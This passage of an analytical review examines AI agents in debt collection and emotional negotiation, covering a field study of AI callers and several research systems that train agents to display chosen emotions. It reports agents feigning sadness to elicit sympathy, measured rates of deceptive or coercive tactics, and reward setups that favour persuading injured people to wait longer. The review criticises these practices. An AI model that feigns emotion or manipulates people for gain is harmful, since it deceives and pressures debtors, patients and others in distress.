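By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue payments than human callers had. Human callers then narrowed the gap to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30, but it barely shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of the next twelve monthly payments. A few days of AI calls seem to have slightly damaged the lender's relationship with these borrowers for a year.

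Human callers rang nearly one more time a day, which may explain part of the early gap. But the AI also did worse in the first call that a borrower answered. Its conversations were 31 seconds shorter, and the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower. Those who did promise were less likely to keep their word, perhaps because people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. In the refund case, a customer who accepts $100 in store credit from an AI agent might likewise feel freer to go to the bank anyway.

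The task may also explain some of the difference. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI callers sold an attractive loan renewal as well as skilled human callers did, as long as the AI callers didn't disclose that they were AI. Asking someone to pay a debt or telling an angry customer that they won't get a full refund is harder than offering someone a loan.

These callers date from around 2021, before the current chatbots, and the lender's upgrades mainly helped them recognise and understand speech better. Choi and colleagues didn't measure anyone's emotions, so the gap can't be attributed to tone alone. A newer model might explain a complicated situation much better and still have trouble getting people to make promises they keep.

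In simulations, language models show a different weakness in the same job. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models tended to concede more than human negotiators. *Everyone is unique* (2026), which gave the simulated debtors different personalities, found that most models proposed repayment plans the debtors could afford but recovered little money. They offered large discounts and accepted first payments below the industry's usual minimum. They also failed to keep the conversations pleasant, and some debtors stopped engaging despite the generous offers, evidently because the models responded poorly to their behavior.

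### Distinct failures of tone

An agent's tone can fail in several separate ways, and correcting one of them can make another worse. The evidence for them also varies in strength:

- The agent buys agreement with concessions. In *Everyone is unique*, most models did this with simulated debtors, though no real borrower was involved.
- It answers blame with blame. GPT-4.1 did so in the sample jersey dispute from Kwon and colleagues, which delayed a deal that was already on offer. Their overall anger scores are weaker evidence because of the doubtful classifier.
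- It gives up on the talks. Gemini-2.0-Flash did so in 53 per cent of jersey disputes, against another copy of itself.
- It confirms a mistake to comfort someone. Ibrahim and colleagues showed this in controlled tests on five models, and sadness made the loss of accuracy worse.
- It shows a feeling that the other side doesn't believe. Côté and colleagues found that this made people demand more from a human negotiator, but whether the same holds for an AI agent is untested.

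## Training agents to choose emotions and resist emotional pressure

Developers might be able to train some of these failures away. A group around Yunbo Long at the University of Cambridge, which also produced the evolved buyers in EvoEmo, has made the most sustained attempt. In *EmoDebt*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from the view that agents copy empathy from patterns in their training data. They argue that an agent without real emotional understanding may escalate when a debtor gets angry and concede unfairly when one sounds desperate, so they train the agent to choose which emotions to show.

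### A creditor agent that plans its own emotions

EmoDebt represents a creditor and negotiates with a debtor's agent over how soon the debtor will repay. GPT-5 generated the 100 test cases, which are all fictional overdue business loans. The study responds to the concern that a debtor's agent could feign anger or distress to get more time.

One might expect the creditor's agent to track the debtor's emotion and respond to it, but its emotional policy doesn't do this. As in EvoEmo, the policy is a table that bases the agent's next emotion only on the agent's own last one. The model that writes the message still reads what the debtor wrote. The search for a good table works as follows:

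1. It starts from a table based on psychological research into how people's emotions change.
2. A program makes 20 random variations of the table and lets each one bargain.
3. Each variation earns a reward based on whether the talks succeed, how soon the debtor agrees to pay and how few turns this takes.
4. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the results so far to predict each variation's reward and how uncertain that prediction is.
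5. The program picks the variation with the largest expected improvement on the best result so far, and repeats the process up to ten times.

These are the results with and without the learned emotions. Repayment times are multiples of the creditor's target, so with a 30-day target, the time in the first row falls from 249 days to 51.

| Creditor's model | Debtor's model | Agreements | Repayment time |
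|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% → 99.7% | 8.3 → 1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | 83.8% → 95.9% | 10.4 → 1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% → 69.3% | 11.8 → 5.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 55.5% → 72.7% | 9.7 → 3.7 |

Long and colleagues also report that the success rate improved by an average of 46 per cent, which doesn't match this table. The first pairing alone improved by that much if it started from the 68.2 per cent given in their text rather than the 88.2 per cent in the table. Based on the table, the agreement rate rose by between 11.5 and 17.2 percentage points.

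It is unclear whether the simulated debtors feigned emotion. Long and colleagues write in one place that they gave the debtors' agents no emotional strategy and in another that they tested seven, and they don't report the results separately. The study also didn't measure how much money the creditor recovered. A simulated debtor loses nothing by agreeing to an early date, because it never has to pay. In the Chinese field study, borrowers were less likely to keep a promise to pay when they had made it to an AI caller, so an agreed date is weak evidence of repayment.

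In the first pairing, choosing emotions at random cut the repayment time from 8.3 times the target to 3.6, though only 73 per cent of those talks ended in agreement. This casts doubt on the idea that the agent has learned which emotion to show, because part of the gain may come from dropping its usual manner, whatever replaces it. Although the agent was designed to withstand feigned distress, one of the learned tables made a neutral creditor feign sadness in its next message 96 per cent of the time, perhaps to elicit sympathy.

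### Reading the debtor's emotion

*EQ-Negotiator* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system from the group, does track the debtor's emotions. A model labels each of the debtor's messages with one of seven emotions, and a payoff table then determines the emotion of the reply. If the debtor is angry, the creditor scores 2 points for a neutral or surprised reply, 1 for a happy, sad, angry or disgusted one, and 0 for a fearful one. The researchers chose these starting values based on psychological theory.

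A second method takes over when at least four of the debtor's last five messages are negative. It continually updates its estimate of which manner suits the negotiation (cooperative, confrontational, distressed or strategic) and picks the emotion that should work best given the recent history.

The system helped a small model, DeepSeek-7B, reach agreement with sad debtors 75 per cent of the time instead of 50. With GPT-4o-mini, agreements with sad debtors rose from 80 to 100 per cent, but the repayment time stayed at 4.1 times the target. With fearful debtors, GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse on both measures. The uncertainty ranges are wide. The creditor's prompt also included the instruction to "always move closer to the debtor's last proposed timeline", so the agent can't hold a limit for long, however well it recognises the debtor's emotions.

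### Three advisers and a changing weight

*EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) combines three methods of choosing the emotion. The first uses the payoff table. The second learns from experience which emotions have worked in similar situations, taking into account both sides' emotions, the stage of the talks and the gap between the offers. The third uses a language model to rate how plausible, appropriate and useful each emotion would be.

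A coordinator gives each adviser a weight and updates it by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old weight by how well the adviser's advice fits what happened:

new weight ∝ old weight × likelihood

Suppose the three advisers start with equal weights and the likelihoods are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The new weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The first adviser then recommends a neutral reply with confidence 0.8, and the other two recommend sadness with confidence 0.7 and 0.6. The neutral reply scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and sadness scores 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.325, so the agent stays neutral. With the original equal weights, it would have chosen sadness.

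The weakness is that, during a negotiation, an adviser gains weight when its recommendation matches the emotion the coordinator selected, whether or not that emotion helped. Only the update after the negotiation depends on the result.

The researchers tested EmoMAS on debt, surgery dates, disaster rescue and a teenager's bedtime. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, it raised the agreement rate from 90 to 100 per cent on debt, from 25 to 65 on rescue and from 60 to 75 on bedtime, while surgery slipped from 86 to 84. They also instructed the opponents in two of the domains to use pressure, play the victim or make threats:

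| Opponent's tactic | Surgery, no guidance | Surgery, EmoMAS | Bedtime, no guidance | Bedtime, EmoMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 20% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Playing the victim | 58% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Threats | 70% | 80% | 76% | 75% |

Reaching more agreements doesn't show that an agent is better at resisting emotional pressure, because it can also reach agreement by giving in. The outcome scores don't settle the question either. In the surgery scenario, a shorter wait scores higher, and the patient is asking for a shorter wait, so the hospital's agent scores higher the more it concedes. In the rescue and bedtime scenarios, the printed formulas reward later times, but the explanations beside them describe earlier times as better. On most of these scores, the ranges for EmoMAS and for an agent without guidance also overlap heavily.

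### Learning which emotion to show and how to word it

*EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the group's most developed system, separates the choice of emotion from the wording. Its premise, shared with Hua and colleagues, is that trained politeness is a weakness in bargaining. An agent told to be angry might still write something vague and polite, so it also has to learn how to turn an emotion into a bargaining move.

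The training uses recorded negotiations, which saves running new ones at every step:

1. Two copies of Qwen3.5-Plus bargain over 80 cases in each domain, 100 times per case. One side gets a random sequence drawn from 28 emotion labels. This produces 8,000 negotiations per domain.
2. Each negotiation gets a score for its result. The score rises when the other side gives more ground than the agent does, especially early on, and an agreement adds 2 points while a failure subtracts 2.
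3. A judge, also Qwen3.5-Plus, scores each of the agent's messages. It rewards concrete proposals and penalises vagueness, repetition and giving in.
4. The first component, the selector, learns from the results which emotion to show at each point.
5. The second component, a smaller model called Qwen2.5-7B, learns the wording by imitating the best quarter of the messages.
6. Further training makes messages that the judge scored above average for their case more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far the model can drift from what it learned by imitation.

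The selector uses Implicit Q-Learning, which estimates Q, the result to expect after showing a given emotion in a given situation, and V, the result to expect from that situation in general. The probability of choosing an emotion is proportional to exp(β × (Q − V)), where β sets how strongly the selector favours the better options. If β is 3 and one emotion's Q is 0.5 higher than another's, the selector is about 4.5 times as likely to choose the emotion with the higher Q.

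The main measure, utility, is the share of the distance between the other side's opening position and the agent's target that the final deal covers. If a debtor first asks for 120 days, the creditor wants 30 and they settle on 60, the utility is 60 ÷ 90, or 67 per cent. A failed negotiation scores zero. These are the averages over 20 new cases per domain, against Qwen3.5-Plus:

| Agent | Debt | Rescue | Surgery | Bedtime |
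|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, no emotion instructions | 5.0 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, random emotions | 40.6 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, learned emotions | 63.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 8.8 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full EmoDistill | 72.2 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same training without emotions | 38.4 | 64.2 | 23.7 | 45.9 |

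The gain on debt is large, and it held against two models the agent wasn't trained against, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o (68.9 against each). But random emotions alone raised Qwen3.5-Plus's score from 5.0 to 40.6, more than half the gain from learned emotions. As in EmoDebt, much of the benefit seems to come from disrupting the model's default behavior.

The results are much less clear in the other domains. In the rescue domain, the full system did worse than the untrained small model, and less than half as well as the version trained without emotions. With only 20 cases and very uneven scores, many of these differences could be due to chance. Against Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller opponent, even the debt agent's utility fell to 13.3.

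Long and colleagues treat the fall from 72.2 to 38.4 on debt as evidence that explicitly choosing an emotion matters. The version without emotions reached a deal only half the time, compared with 90 per cent for the full system, though the terms of its deals were nearly as good. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this version, as they partly acknowledge, because it learned only from messages by an agent that was acting out an emotion, and it couldn't see which one. A fairer version would learn from negotiations without assigned emotions.

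The simplest training had the small model imitate good messages, with no choice of emotion and no further scoring by the judge. This raised its utility in debt negotiations from 8.8 to 55.0, almost three-quarters of the full system's gain.

### An exchange that tests a claim of hardship

None of these systems has a step for finding out whether the distress is real. Suppose a small manufacturer owes $15,700. The creditor wants payment in 30 days, and its agent may accept 60 days from anyone and 90 with proof of hardship. Only staff can agree to more. The debtor writes that its largest customer has gone bankrupt, that the owner hasn't slept for a week, and that it needs 180 days. The agent could reply:

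> I'm sorry. Losing your largest customer would put most small firms in trouble. I can agree to 60 days now. If you send me the bankruptcy notice or last month's bank statement, I can make that 90. I can't go beyond 90, but I can pass the same document to a colleague who can.

A plea can change what the agent asks about, but the agent improves its offer only when it sees proof. If the debtor sends the notice, the agent offers 90 days and a referral. If the debtor sends a more desperate message and no document, the offer stays at 60 days, so a debtor who was pretending gets only what the creditor would have given anyone. The agent should still suggest other kinds of proof, because an honest debtor may not have received a notice yet.

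EQ-Negotiator would handle this exchange badly. Its emotion-detection prompt instructs the model to label a message as anger when the debtor explains a hardship and also resists the creditor's terms. The manufacturer does both, as would nearly anyone who truly couldn't pay. The researchers' ethical check also counts empathy without a meaningful concession as "false empathy". An agent that sympathised again while keeping to 60 days would therefore do worse on that check than one that gave way, even if it was right to wait for the document.

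### Whether using emotion well amounts to understanding it

Some would say that an agent that uses emotion well already understands it, at least in the sense that matters in a negotiation. *EQ-Negotiator* (Liu, Long and Brintrup, 2025), an earlier paper with the same name, comes close to this view. It contrasts passive empathy with "affective reasoning", which uses emotion to steer the talks towards a resolution, for example by showing measured anger to a client who stays hostile. People also judge a human mediator's grasp of emotion largely by results, and it would be odd to insist that a mediator who reliably calms angry parties and gets fair settlements doesn't understand anger.

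This standard is reasonable, but it requires the agent's choices to depend on the other side's emotion in the right way. EmoDebt's table doesn't meet it, because it would prescribe the same sequence for a furious debtor and a frightened one. The wording might still differ, but that would be due to the underlying model, not the training. EmoDistill's selector is more likely to meet the standard because it takes the conversation into account.

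Understanding should also carry over to new situations, but the evidence that it does is mixed. The version of EmoDistill trained on surgery scored 64.3 on debt, far above the untrained model. But the version trained on debt scored only 9.8 on bedtime, below the untrained model's 15.0, even though the agent wants a smaller number than its opponent in both debt and bedtime negotiations. A person who learned when to be firm and when to reassure by negotiating with debtors would probably not become worse at talking to a teenager.

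These scores are limited evidence because the opponents were language models acting out an emotion, often with an instruction to make concessions. A policy that beats them may exploit the behavior of a particular model, and the collapse against Qwen2.5-3B suggests that EmoDistill's policy partly does. The studies also support each other less than their number suggests, because they share a lead author and the same debt cases, and two use the same payoff table. *An Adaptive Emotion-Aware Strategy for Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Çakan and Aydogan, 2025), from another group, had people negotiate with a robot, which is the kind of test these systems still need.

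A direct test would use the exchange with the manufacturer. Researchers could keep the plea the same and vary only whether the bankruptcy notice arrives, then keep the notice the same and vary how desperate the plea sounds. An agent that understands what the distress is about should respond much more to the notice than to how desperate the plea sounds, while an agent that has learned only which emotional displays get good results would have no particular reason to do so.

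### The risk to people in real distress

A debtor's hardship in these simulations has no consequences outside the conversation, so conceding to a distressed debtor counts as a loss whether or not the story is true. EmoDebt and EmoDistill do not reward agents for treating an honest plea differently from a false one. An agent can therefore learn to resist both equally and still earn the maximum reward.

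Even an agent that tried to detect lies would wrongly suspect many honest people. Suppose 100 debtors plead hardship and 20 of them are pretending. If the agent catches 75 per cent of the pretenders and suspects 20 per cent of the honest debtors, it will suspect 15 pretenders and 16 honest debtors. If it asks everyone for the same document instead, it doesn't have to guess from tone, but the request burdens people who are already struggling.

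The goal itself can be badly wrong, as in the rescue and surgery cases. In EmoDistill, the agent's score rises the longer an injured survivor or a patient agrees to wait. EmoMAS uses the same rescue cases, with a robot dog as the negotiator, and instructs the survivor in its prompts to raise their estimate of how long they can last if the rescuers need more time. Persuading an injured person to name a higher number doesn't change how long they can survive. A rescue service would want the true number, so an agent that scores well here may be doing harm.

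Training an agent to show emotions for gain also risks making it manipulative. Long and colleagues had GPT-5 look for deceptive or coercive tactics in the EmoMAS rescue conversations. When GPT-4o-mini faced a survivor who used pressure, the manipulation rate was 62 per cent for the payoff table alone, 51 per cent for the full system and 42 per cent for the adviser that judges whether an emotion is plausible and appropriate. They give no figure for an agent without emotional guidance, so it is unclear how much the training added. In EQ-Negotiator, emotional guidance slightly reduced the use of pressure, from 0.35 instances per negotiation to 0.20 with GPT-4o-mini.

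Long and colleagues write that EmoDistill is suitable only for negotiations between agents, with logging and other safeguards, and that nobody should use it to manipulate people. They also argue that modelling emotional influence can protect users whose agents would otherwise give way to it. That defence is fair for two firms' purchasing agents, but it is harder to apply to debtors, patients and teenagers, who in real life would often write their own messages. An agent that says it is sad about someone's debt to get paid sooner is deceiving that person, even if the terms are fair.

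### Limits outside the model and handing over to a person

A firm can prevent the most expensive mistakes without training the agent. The $100 cap in the shop's payment system applies no matter how badly the model reads people or whether the customer is sincere. None of the group's studies used a hard limit as a baseline, so they don't show that emotional training adds any benefit once a limit is in place.

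Software could stop the agent from offering the full $100 at once by releasing the credit in stages, for example $40 at the start and the rest only after the agent has checked the shop's records for the two ignored messages.

The agent could also promise a refund that the system then refuses, which would make an angry customer angrier. To prevent that, a separate program could decide the offer before the language model writes the message, then check that the message matches the offer. The opponents in TERMS-Bench work much like this, so the design is practical for bargaining over a single price. That doesn't show that customers would be satisfied, and rules would be harder to write for a dispute over a repair, a credit and an apology.

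Some field evidence supports handing cases to a person. At the Chinese lender, human callers quickly made up most of the AI's shortfall once they took over. But some of the harm lasted, which suggests that a handover works better before the agent has damaged the relationship. The lender handed over every unpaid case on a fixed day, so the study can't show whether an agent would pick the right cases to hand over.

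Unless someone may be in danger, a shop should probably transfer customers from its AI agent to a person based on what they report, such as a lost job or an unanswered message, not on how upset they sound. Otherwise, the customers who are best at acting distressed would reach a person first.
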